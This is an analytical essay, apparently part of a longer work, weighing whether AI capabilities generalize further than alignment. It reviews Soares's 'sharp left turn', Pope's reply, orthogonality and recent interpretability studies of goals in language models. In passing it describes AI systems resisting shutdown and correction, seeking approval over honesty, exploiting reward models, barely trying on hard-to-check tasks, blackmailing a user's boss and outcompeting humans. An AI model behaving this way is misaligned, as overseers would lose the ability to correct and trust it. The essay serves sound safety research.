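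The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems having goals ambitious enough to make power useful. In Brown and Young's mazes, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and an agent gains nothing from money, allies or staying switched on afterwards. Although experiments of this kind can show a trained agent running competently to the wrong place, they cannot establish whether training would give a more general system plans that extend beyond its task.

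## Whether feedback corrects capabilities more than goals

The asymmetry claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills hold up better in new situations than the goals its developers intended. The basis for the claim is that bad reasoning leads to wrong predictions, crashed programs and failed plans whatever the AI's goal, while an AI that reasons well towards an unintended goal may have none of these problems. The game experiments showed that small agents can keep their skills in new situations without keeping the intended goal. The asymmetry claim, if true, is a reason to expect the same of very capable ones.

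### The free parameter

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for the claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not last through it.

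Writing software and running a laboratory are different jobs, but both reward an agent for weighing evidence and foreseeing consequences. Soares thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. In his view, good reasoning is therefore an "attractor well", which systems slide into from many starting points. But the same reasoning can serve many aims, so the well doesn't determine what a system optimizes for. Soares sees no equally strong well that pulls a system's aims towards the ones people prefer.

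A formula makes the difference easier to see. A planner of the sort he has in mind chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

where P is its estimate of how likely each outcome is and U is how much it values that outcome. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 tasks, and that in 990 of them telling the truth and telling people what they want to hear earn the same reward. All the tasks take place in the same world, so every one of them can expose a mistake in P. Only ten can expose a mistake in U.

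Soares also thinks that growing competence will damage any good behaviour developers have instilled. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. It teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for avoiding drastic side effects. The AI also learns to answer moral questions as well as it answers others, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply. Its training in reasoning still works, including the training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but its training to accept shutdown now competes with its instrumental reasons to survive. To plan successfully in difficult fields, the AI has to anticipate obstacles, including human attempts to correct it.

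Soares borrows a test of success from Yudkowsky, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. The copying takes great capability, so an AI that did it and then stopped would show that people can direct such a capable AI and keep it within limits. Soares doesn't think the problem is beyond human ability, but he thinks almost nobody is working on it. He acknowledges that the post mostly states his position and leaves many counterarguments unanswered.

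### Orthogonality as a claim about training

Soares in effect describes how training moves a system on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and final goals. He argues that training moves the system far along the intelligence axis, but that nothing in training moves it towards goals people would want. This is close to the orthogonality thesis restated as a claim about training. It is also a claim about how systems change, which is the kind Armstrong said he would not try to prove.

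The restated claim still depends on the original one. If the moral realists who reject orthogonality are right, whatever leads agents to reason well also leads them toward good goals, so their goals can't vary freely. Soares denies that anything leads agents toward good goals in this way, and so assumes that highly capable agents' goals are not corrected automatically.

He also goes beyond the thesis by predicting that alignment will fail by default. The fact that the goal is a free parameter does not justify this prediction, because other things can settle the goal even if competence does not. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent's training history predicted most of its choices between unfamiliar objects, and a company that trains an AI on many examples of helpful behaviour is trying to set its goal. The argument gives developers a good reason not to expect competence to settle the goal,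 but it does not show how likely their own efforts are to fail.

The argument also assumes that a capable AI, like an ideal planner, has a goal that someone could in principle swap for another. The systems people can build may become highly competent through a jumble of habits and partial aims, from which nobody could extract a single goal U. Others, such as a program that only simulates physics or designs chips, may be useful without pursuing goals in the wider world. The pressure to resist shutdown would be weaker in both kinds of system.

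### What training rewards and what an agent repairs

Soares says little about why training would shape goals less reliably than skills. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives more detail in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026).

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it did. Bushnaq argues that general capabilities lower almost any loss, so developers can teach them even by accident. Real training environments contain mislabelled data, software bugs and unforeseen strategies. A team that meant to make a model memorize weather data but trained it on the Spanish Wikipedia would still end up with a more knowledgeable model. A model that learns to cheat its grader also gains skills, because fooling a good grader requires them.

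Such mistakes do much more damage to goals. If raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, training favours agreeableness. Bushnaq gives the example of an AI with something like human empathy, which might spend part of its training wondering whether working through millions of calculus problems is really the best way to do good. A rival with an odder goal that concentrated on the calculus would score slightly better, so training would favour the rival. In the corridor game the intended goal and the proxy earned the same reward, but here the intended goal earns less because a well-meaning AI does not behave quite as the graders expect.

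Bushnaq doesn't measure this effect, and the calculus example is weak because a well-meaning AI might realize that its developers need it to solve the problems, and stop worrying. The rater example is more convincing, since a sincere AI cannot recover the lost reward without becoming less sincere. But both examples involve faults in the reward, so they support the general claim that training produces unintended goals more than goal misgeneralization in the narrow sense.

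His other argument concerns an AI that is already capable. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model to expect that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. The model later relies on this pattern while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, and the results make no sense. It can trace the error to the logarithm and rely on the pattern less next time, without help from its trainers. A wrong logarithm makes the simulation less useful whatever the model's goal in running it.

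Suppose flawed ratings have taught a model to value seeming nice and also, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. The developers wanted only niceness. If the model notices that it values making people dependent, it won't get a nonsensical result that shows this value is a mistake. It can consider whether it likes having this value, but only by using the values it already has. It might reject the value, but it might equally drop niceness instead or blend the two into something new.

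Bushnaq's argument supports the claim that goals are not corrected automatically better than the argument from reflective stability does, because it allows for a model whose goals are muddled and can change. He concludes only that the changes will not be directed toward what the developers intended. Like Soares, he does not answer the moral realists' objection.

An AI that wanted above all to have the values its developers meant to give it would have an outside standard for correcting its goals. It would treat a mismatch as an error, like a wrong logarithm, and could ask the developers about it. Bushnaq answers that developers would first have to instil this desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. That is fair, but it means that feedback corrects capabilities more than goals only by default, and that the right goal could remove this asymmetry. It is unclear how exact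 the goal would have to be. An AI that wanted its developers to be *satisfied* would also have a reason to consult them, but it would have a reason to control what they see as well.

### Whether people can supply the missing feedback

Developers already correct goals on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a model's answers determine its reward, so a harmful answer can reduce the reward as much as a false one. In principle, this feedback could shape goals as strongly as it shapes skills, and developers can add more of it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) suggests training models on decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if given the opportunity. It warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner.

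This objection works wherever people can recognize good behaviour. A badly designed bridge fails in simulation even if everyone involved is confused, whereas ratings include the raters' mistakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) suggests that some training environments may reward models for apparent success, and reports that models seem to barely try on writing and conceptual tasks that are very hard to check. These are impressions from using the models, not measurements, but they are what one would expect if training could correct goals only as well as people can check behaviour. Feedback may also correct capabilities more than goals because data about the world are cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want.

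Training an AI on flawed ratings does not necessarily make it value ratings. When developers penalize a lie, training changes the network so that it lies less in similar situations. This may generalize to other situations as honesty or as something else. Imperfect feedback can therefore produce a good goal, but developers still need a way to detect bad ones, and any measure they use will also be imperfect. What people say they want, what they choose and what later satisfies them often differ. Still, people are probably inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, and almost everyone is sure they don't want to be killed. Human feedback may be good enough to prevent catastrophe when people understand what an AI is proposing to do.

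Another objection is that human values may not be too complicated to learn, because a model that has read a large part of the internet probably has a detailed concept of them already. Training may only have to connect the model's behaviour to that concept. This is a reply to the argument that a training method that favours simple solutions should find good reasoning before human values, since general reasoning may follow a few simple laws while a full description of what people value would be enormous. The costs of an early example fit the objection. OpenAI spent millions of dollars training the language model GPT-3 and only thousands fine-tuning it to summarize text.

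Suppose that spelling out human values from scratch would take a million bits, and that a model already has 2²⁰ (about a million) concepts, one of which is "what people value". Picking out that concept takes only 20 bits, so the complexity of human values hardly matters. But picking out "what people approve of", another of the model's concepts, takes the same 20 bits. The short description makes the intended goal easier to learn, but no easier to distinguish from similar goals. Fine-tuning might also teach a model many special cases instead of connecting its behaviour to any one concept.

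Human feedback should be weakest when AI does work that people cannot evaluate. More capable AI might help, because it can assist with judging the work as well as doing it. In a scheme called debate, for example, AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. Overseers also have some natural advantages, since they can inspect a model's internals and test it in simulated situations.

Debate still needs a reliable judge, however, and the helpers learn from human feedback too. If an AI searches hard for answers that win approval, honest helpers must be able to expose deception in nearly every case, because the search will find the exceptions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that the models of its time had not yet posed this difficulty, since people could still understand the models' work by reviewing it directly. Success at overseeing such models is weak evidence that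 people can oversee models whose work they cannot review.

### Testing along the way

Soares's prediction looks less alarming if no sudden leap occurs. AI companies try to improve every skill that has commercial value, so progress in each may be fairly smooth. Developers could then test their safety methods on one system before relying on them in a slightly stronger one.

The behaviour of present systems gives some grounds for hope. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the possibility that these systems behave well because of a tangle of alien drives. If such a tangle already produces fairly safe behaviour in new situations, a similar one might do so in more powerful systems. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no human would make.

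The value of this record depends on why the systems behaved well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that standard tests are not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, because networks that perform equally well in training can generalize differently. Gradual progress gives developers more tests and probably makes the first failures smaller. It helps much less if an AI behaves well only while failure would have consequences for it.

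Soares gives the record very little weight, and he isn't reassured that a model can answer moral questions. He says that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect a more intelligent chimpanzee to remove its hunger drive once it understands that evolution favours spreading its genes. He admits that people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects, so those who are sceptical now will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't name these thresholds, though he hopes to recognize them when he sees them, so his prediction is very hard to test in advance.

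### The human precedent

Soares's main evidence for both a leap in capability and the failure of alignment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both tended to spread their genes. Later humans became able to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. With machines, they also came to far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

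*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the leap to culture. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die, but humans pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes only one per generation. Even if just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. In his account, ancestral brains improved smoothly, and progress accelerated once people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

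AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. Pope says that to reproduce the human leap, developers would have to build a learner whose own training signal contained nothing about human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the process that designed it, and let it run without supervision. Even a developer who cared only about capabilities would have no reason to do this, because it would waste so much computing power.

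Pope also rejects the lesson about values, because each modern brain starts afresh and learns in a modern environment. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore the products of separate training runs, not of one mind trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. The signals that train a brain during its lifetime include pleasure and pain, but not genetic fitness. Judged by those signals, people have not strayed very far. Someone who understood the brain's innate rewards 100,000 years ago could plausibly have predicted that people would still love their children, feel for members of their own group and want revenge.

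Pope's explanation of the leap is persuasive and removes much of the reason to expect AI to repeat it. But the asymmetry claim doesn't require a leap, since an uncorrected goal can also do harm after years of steady progress. Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible if AI starts to do AI research or collect its own training data. He considers self-collected data the greater risk, because it could create feedback loops that lead an AI away from human values.

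He nevertheless expects alignment techniques to keep working through such jumps. He pairs eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, with each of eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. He is less confident about techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, and he urges researchers to measure the interference. Most of these advances are engineering improvements, such as ways to train a network with less memory. If a rating method still works after a change like that, developers can be more confident in it, but they still won't know whether a model that learned to be honest on questions they can check will also be honest on questions they can't.

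A narrower version of the evolutionary analogy survives Pope's criticism. Bushnaq points out that a surge of adrenaline can help someone escape a tiger but hinder them in a mathematics test. People who want to do well in the test try to stay calm. Contraception has weakened the connection between sex and reproduction, but few people try to get rid of their desire for sex for that reason. So a mind can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's standard of success, however many training runs separate it from its ancestors. But humans are a single example, and their ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to attach a desire to. A language model can have a concept of what its developers want before they train it to act accordingly.

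### Goals lost and goals never learned

Humans never had genetic fitness as a goal, so they did not lose it. Yet the phrase "capabilities generalize further than alignment" suggests that an AI leaves training with both skills and good goals, and then keeps only the skills.

In 2023, a commenter questioned this reading below *New roles on my team*, a job announcement from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The commenter said the usual arguments do not show that skills work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness. Instead, the commenter said, they support the claim that training on diverse tasks gives an AI general capabilities but never robustly good goals, because other goals are about as simple and perform just as well. The person defending the asymmetry claim agreed this was a fair summary.

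Strictly speaking, a goal fails to generalize only if the AI learned a good goal and then lost it. If an AI learned to seek approval when its developers wanted honesty, its goal does generalize, because it keeps seeking approval in new situations. The behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization can still cover this case.

Soares's post contains both ideas. He writes that an AI's alignment will be "revealed to be shallow", which suggests that the AI never fully had the right goals. But he also writes that growing capability is "liable to break a bunch of your existing alignment properties", which suggests that the AI had some alignment worth keeping.

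The argument from reflective stability applies to good final goals as much as to bad ones, so it conflicts with the idea that capable AI will lose good goals. If we expect a superintelligent paperclip-maximizer to keep its goal, we should expect a truly kind superintelligence to keep its goal too.

An AI could lose a habit or a weak motive more easily than a final goal. OpenMind's AI had learned a habit of letting certain characters remove it from games. If it also had a long-term goal and became better at reasoning, it would notice that the two conflicted and might abandon the habit. Similarly, Bushnaq's model has a mixture of niceness and sycophancy, and might give up either. The prediction that alignment will break therefore makes most sense for an AI that finishes training with mixed motives, of which the good ones are weak or superficial.

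The two possibilities call for different precautions. If training never instilled the intended goal, the problem exists before deployment, and developers who understood the network well enough could find it then. If the AI has a good but fragile motive, the same inspection might find nothing wrong, and the danger would depend on how the AI changes later. As long as it gains new skills only through training that people supervise, they have a chance to reinforce the motive at the same time. If it keeps learning from its own successes and failures without supervision, its skills will keep improving, but it may get no more feedback on whether its goals are the ones its developers intended.

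## Whether goals are learned together with capabilities

The argument that feedback corrects skills more than goals assumes that one can improve without the other. Some critics reply that a model learns human values from the same text as everything else, and learns them more easily. Others hold that a trained network has no distinct goal that could go wrong while its skills stay intact. A few expect competition among AIs to eliminate any goal that does not help an AI become more intelligent. If any of these critics is right, goals and capabilities are coupled, and the important question is which goals the coupling favours.

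### Learning values from human writing

The exact opposite of the asymmetry claim is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. One argument for this view began with a passing guess in a paper on training language models with human feedback. The guess was that the reward model (the network that scores answers as human raters would) usually generalizes better than the policy (the network that produces the answers). If judgment holds up better in new situations than the ability to act, an AI far from its training should lose competence before it becomes malign.

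The argument includes five reasons to expect this. First, reward models are small. Developers often make a working one by adding a layer or two to an existing language model, with little further effort. Second, a judge can play safe by scoring any doubtful outcome as bad, whereas an agent in an uncertain world needs the right mixture of caution and exploration. Third, judging is usually easier than producing, as with checking a proof and finding one. Fourth, most human problems seem to come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Fifth, small children know what they want, even in new situations, years before they can bring it about.

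All this fits the idea that a model learns a detailed concept of human values from ordinary writing with almost no extra training, but that learning to act coherently for weeks in a messy world is much harder.

This is a convincing account of what language models know, but less so of what they pursue. In training with human feedback, the judge and the agent are usually different networks, and even a perfect judge cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same answers, as in the corridor game.

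Rewarding a model for confessing to bad intentions would not solve this, because it might learn to confess whether or not it had any. If developers rewarded only confessions that came with proof, the model might learn to misbehave so that it could supply the proof.

Even a single network may contain information that it does not act on. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Before the model started to reason about a move, the probes classified with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in positions not used to train them.

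The researchers then used the model's choices to infer how much it valued each position, and from this they calculated the belief-action gap. The gap is the value the model lost by making its actual move instead of the best move given what it appeared to believe. It averaged 0.47 before the model reasoned and 0.27 afterwards, so reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

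The experiment concerned walls rather than values, and Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify what caused each failure. It supports only the general point that a model can have a piece of information without acting on it. But that is enough to show that a model will not necessarily do what people want just because it understands what they want.

Judging work is also not always easier than doing it. A programmer can write a piece of software in an afternoon, but it may take far longer to establish that nobody can break into it, because that requires ruling out every possible attack. If an AI delivered a million lines of code that would supposedly produce a cure for cancer and do no harm, checking that the code was harmless could be harder than writing it. Developers could demand a proof of safety that a computer can check, but this would protect people only if every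 developer demanded one.

Defenders of the argument answer that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Employers check their workers' output, researchers review papers, and people buy good air conditioners without knowing how to build one. The defenders are right about these cases, which helps explain why human feedback works as well as it does. But a buyer soon finds out whether an air conditioner cools the room, whereas flaws in an AI's work may take longer to appear, and the AI may have learned how its evaluators make their judgments.

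The argument's proponents concede its most serious difficulty, which is that a policy that optimizes directly against a reward model can find and exploit the model's errors, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, as it typically is. This undermines the point about playing safe. A judge can mark down doubtful outcomes only if it recognizes them as doubtful, and an intensive search will find outcomes that the judge scores confidently and wrongly. The small size of reward models, which was supposed to show that judging is easy, is then a weakness.

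The analogies with people are even weaker. People disagree sharply about whether a given president was great. A defender can reply that each side judges correctly by its own values, but an AI that learns from many people's ratings would still have to settle on some values. A toddler's wants are robust, but they are the toddler's own, and the asymmetry claim is compatible with an AI's own goals being just as robust.

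### Planners and habits

Another objection is that most trained systems have no separate goal. Treating the goal as a free parameter suits a planner, which predicts the result of each action and then ranks the results. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts this direct optimization with amortized optimization, in which a network learns in advance to map situations directly to answers. Almost all of today's machine learning is amortized.

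A courier who has a map of a town with 1,000 junctions can work out a route to any address, and needs only the new address when the destination changes. A second courier has made the same delivery for years and remembers which way to turn at each junction. That takes 1,000 remembered turns and almost no thought. To be as flexible as the first courier by memory alone, the second would need a set of turns for each of the 1,000 possible destinations, or about a million turns.

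*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that keeping goals separate from capabilities takes a lot of computation. Engineers can give a planner such as PlaNet a new reward model and keep the rest, but a policy trained for one reward may do very badly at another because the goal is built into its learned behavior. Engineers accept this limitation because a planner has to search afresh for each decision. With four possible moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million. A network trained only on a single reward may also never learn features of the world that don't affect that reward, and nobody can recover those features from it later.

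On this view, full flexibility about goals is one end of a trade-off, and designers should expect most systems to fall short of it. If flexibility remains hard to achieve at high levels of capability, the future may contain many specialized systems and no general one. That would be reassuring, since a system with knowledge of only one task lacks most of the knowledge it would need to resist the people who run it. The essay does not say how steep the trade-off will be. Readers also objected that the orthogonality thesis is not about switching goals, and the author agreed to look for another name, suggesting "well factoredness".

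The argument is right that a habit has no goal that can be separated from it, but goal misgeneralization doesn't require a separate goal. It only requires habits that serve the intended goal and a proxy equally well during training. The CoinRun agent's network turned pixels directly into actions, and the agent still ran skilfully past the coin. Similarly, if the customer moves and nobody tells the second courier, he will still drive to the old address without getting lost.

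Entanglement also makes mistakes in a policy harder to correct, because engineers have to retrain the habits themselves and may not know which ones depend on the mistake.

### Goals that move as intelligence grows

*Orthogonality is expensive* is about how engineers build systems, while Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites in support, is about minds in general. The thesis holds that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, so it rejects the strong form of orthogonality. It also rejects the view that all sufficiently intelligent agents arrive at the same final goal.

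One reason is that goals are defined using concepts, and learning changes concepts. Someone who wants to save souls and then stops believing in souls has to decide what the old goal now means, if it means anything. An office worker can easily identify a paperclip, but it is hard to pick one out in a description of the world in terms of fundamental physics. Another reason is that thinking exposes inconsistencies. People who study risk sometimes conclude that they have been far too cautious about small bets, and it is hard to say whether they have corrected a belief or changed a value.

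Beliefs and values are difficult to separate even in an ideal planner, because it multiplies probabilities by values, and a difference in one can cancel out a difference in the other. Suppose one farmer thinks a drought has a probability of 1/2, while another puts it at 2/3 but cares half as much about anything that happens in a drought. The first farmer gives results in drought and in rain weights of 1/2 each, and the second gives them weights of 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/3 × 1, which are both 1/3. Since both farmers weight drought and rain equally, they will make the same decisions, and nobody could tell from those decisions which farmer thought a drought was more likely.

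Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from capability misgeneralization. An agent that runs past the coin might want to reach the wall, or it might want reward and wrongly expect to find it at the wall. It behaves equally badly in the game either way. The difference would show only if the agent could learn that there is no reward at the wall. An agent that wanted reward would then have a reason to welcome the correction, unlike one that wanted to reach the wall.

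It is also doubtful that real minds divide neatly into goals and capabilities. Practical minds can only approximate an ideal planner, and human brains seem to mix prediction, habit, language and desire in almost every part. The case for the obliqueness thesis consists of several informal arguments, which don't amount to a proof.

If the thesis is true, it weakens the argument from reflective stability, on which an intelligent agent will protect its final goal. An agent might want to protect its goal, but the goal's meaning could still change as the agent learned more. However, the thesis does not imply that a bad goal would drift towards a good one, and the same drift would affect an AI that began with the goals its developers intended. As one reader pointed out, alignment matters as much as ever if mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values suit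 people.

### The claim that orthogonality fails for language models

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. Its argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves a turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. The real world has far more possibilities, so a machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would never finish listing them. It would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, computer viruses, nesting birds and much else.

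Living things avoid this problem by ignoring nearly everything, and their values determine what they ignore. According to the paper, language models do the same with values they learn from human writing. A model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a word such as "wrong" because most writers would. The paper also claims there is zero probability that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

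The frame problem gives good reason to think that any useful intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, but not that this sense must be humane. Chess programs ignore most possible games by looking for moves that help them win. If developers reward a language model for finishing long tasks, it may learn to treat whatever helps finish them as relevant. A model that learned its values from very different writing would have a different sense of relevance and might be just as capable, which is all the orthogonality thesis claims.

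The paper's own examples suggest that a plausible step can still be unethical. It warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence with which to blackmail the user's boss. It proposes training models to refuse such steps, but grants that nobody can guarantee that these guardrails will hold. In the blackmail case, the model uses harmful means to reach an ordinary end, which is a smaller version of the danger that the paper dismisses when the goal is making paperclips. The argument still gives a reason to expect that the goals of models trained on human writing will start out much closer to human values than a random goal would be, which is useful for assessing the likelihood claim.

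Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that language models mix their values with their other judgements, though not in a useful way. They wrote sentences that varied independently in the morality of the action described and the number of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the ratings given by the open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammaticality score of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water projects.

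The closed models tested did not confuse morality with grammar, but several models, both open and closed, confused it with economic value. They rated an object as less valuable when it appeared in a sentence about someone doing harm. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between morality and economic value was 0.73.

The influence ran mainly one way, since bad grammar hardly affected the moral ratings. When Cho and colleagues found the direction in the network's activity that represented moral value and reversed it, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. In this case, weakening the link between values and skills made the model more competent, so an AI company that wanted a better proofreader would have a reason to remove that link.

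Values are also only loosely coupled to one another. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compares the attention heads associated with different values. Attention heads are the components of a language model that fetch information from earlier in the text. Most pairs of values were only weakly correlated. Harmlessness and honesty were fairly strongly correlated in one small model, while helpfulness and honesty were on average the least related pair. Training that makes a model more helpful may therefore do little to make it more honest.

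### Looking for goals inside language models

If a language model's goals were inseparable from its skills, researchers should not be able to locate or change the goals separately. Two groups tried to do this in 2026 and got different results.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also tested gpt-oss-20b in mazes. When the model needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal square, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of all runs in that maze, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical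 maze without the key.

The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The result resembles that of Langosco and colleagues, whose agents collected keys they could not use, except that nobody had rewarded this model for opening chests. If the researchers are right, general training data can give a model an unintended goal as well as a humane one. The effect was small, though, and the model nearly always reached the goal square in the maze without a door.

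Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's apparent internal map of the maze, which had about 70 per cent of the squares right. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four directions, but they suggest that many failures came from a faulty map and not from a wrong goal. This is the kind of separation between goal and capability that would count against the objection. But the researchers could not confirm it by intervening on the network. Editing one layer at a time did not change the model's moves, and only editing every layer at once had an effect.

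Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a model that writes computer code. They gave it programs to write in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its members. They found 122 attention heads, out of thousands, whose combined output represented the step the model was about to carry out. They could turn this output into an English description three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began a step, and about 90 per cent of the time the description matched what the model then did.

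They also copied the output into a half-written program in another programming language. The model then carried out the copied step and wrote it correctly for the new language, with an average success rate of about 87 per cent. The model had therefore represented which step to carry out separately from how to write it in a particular language.

The model seems to have repeatedly read the task in its instructions, compared it with what it had written so far, and done whatever was left, rather than holding on to a goal as a person holds on to an intention. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made a wider set of 250 heads read the task from different instructions, the model switched to the new task about 94 per cent of the time.

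Orthogonality is easy to achieve for goals of this kind, because the network's skills stay the same when a user replaces the goal by typing a new prompt. A reader of *orthogonality is expensive* had suggested something similar, that large language models are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible given their training data. That is a much wider range of goals than a single habit allows, though still narrower than the range in Bostrom's thesis.

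But the model checks for palindromes because its instructions ask it to, not as a final goal. Its tendency to follow some instructions and refuse others comes from training, and neither study tried to move that tendency from one model to another. The closest evidence is a handful of examples from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, which then also gave bad advice on unrelated subjects. In one example, a user complained about her husband. Just before the model answered, the same 122-head method produced a description of advising drastic action, while the original model was preparing a milder answer. These examples suggest that a bad tendency acts through the same mechanism as an ordinary task. If so, the model's skills would be available to whichever goal it learned first.

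### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that intelligence does not make an agent moral and that a brilliant paperclip-maximizer could exist, but denies that training, self-improvement and competition are likely to produce one. It argues that agents that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world for their own sake should outcompete agents that treat these things only as means to something trivial.

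The argument depends on how hard it is to keep a trivial goal. A paperclip-maximizer has to preserve the concept of a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes radically, and keep caring about paperclips after it learns that it cares only because of an accident of training. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that accept them. The essay cites humans as evidence that goals do not stay small, since their urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

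The usual answer is that a paperclip-maximizer can do science and gather resources for as long as they are useful, so its final goal puts it at no disadvantage. The essay argues that this ignores the effort of translating between the goal and an ever-changing picture of the world. It doesn't estimate how much effort this takes, but even a small disadvantage could matter in a long contest. If a group of AIs starts out equal to a rival and shrinks by 1 per cent relative to it in each round of competition, the group will be 37 per cent of the rival's size after 100 rounds. But if the group starts out ten times larger, the rival needs about 229 rounds to catch up, and the group may have ended the competition by then.

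The essay acknowledges a crucial objection, that a system with a stupid goal might need to win only once. It replies that ruling everything would be hard enough to keep rewarding intelligence, and that no empire in history has escaped the pressure to adapt. But empires had rivals and subjects they could not fully control, and a dominant AI might have neither.

Some critics also say the essay refutes something that nobody believes. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as Arbital states it, is about how difficult it would be to build an agent with a given goal, not about which goals would win a competition. Other critics point out that learning where a goal came from is no reason to give it up, just as people keep their evolved desires after learning about evolution.

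A third criticism is that competition does not always favour intelligence. Thinking uses energy and time, so selection also works against any intelligence whose benefits don't make up for this. Ants have been extremely successful with little intelligence. Simple machines that copied themselves quickly and spread through space might reach the available resources before more intelligent ones. Defenders reply that intelligence has greatly benefited humans, and that the winners of a complicated contest would probably use minds of many sizes. Neither side has evidence about competition among advanced AIs. The essay lists observations that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their original training targets through large changes in how they understand the world.

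Even if the essay is right, the winning AIs would value intelligence and the resources it needs for their own sake, so no amount of success would give them a reason to stop. The essay acknowledges that it doesn't follow that they would love humans. Its argument would rule out AIs that only want to make paperclips, but it would not reduce the danger to people.

### Which goals the coupling favours

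Evidence that capability shapes goals does not by itself refute the asymmetry claim, because the resulting goals may not be the ones developers intended. A merchant, for example, may become greedier as he becomes more skilled, which is no reason to trust him with the accounts.

Learning from human writing is the only link between goals and capabilities considered here that points even roughly towards the intended goals, and its influence may depend on what developers do next. According to a comment on *orthogonality is expensive*, a system trained to chat should be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power. The reverse should hold for a system trained to win long strategic games. If developers build the second kind of system on top of the first, its goals could move away from what people want while remaining closely tied to its skills.

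To refute the asymmetry claim, critics would have to show that, in situations where the intended goal and its proxies require different actions, systems pursue the intended goal more closely as they become more capable. Better answers to ethics questions would not be enough, because a model whose only goal is to please its graders would benefit just as much from learning to give them.

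## What happens to trained values in language models outside training

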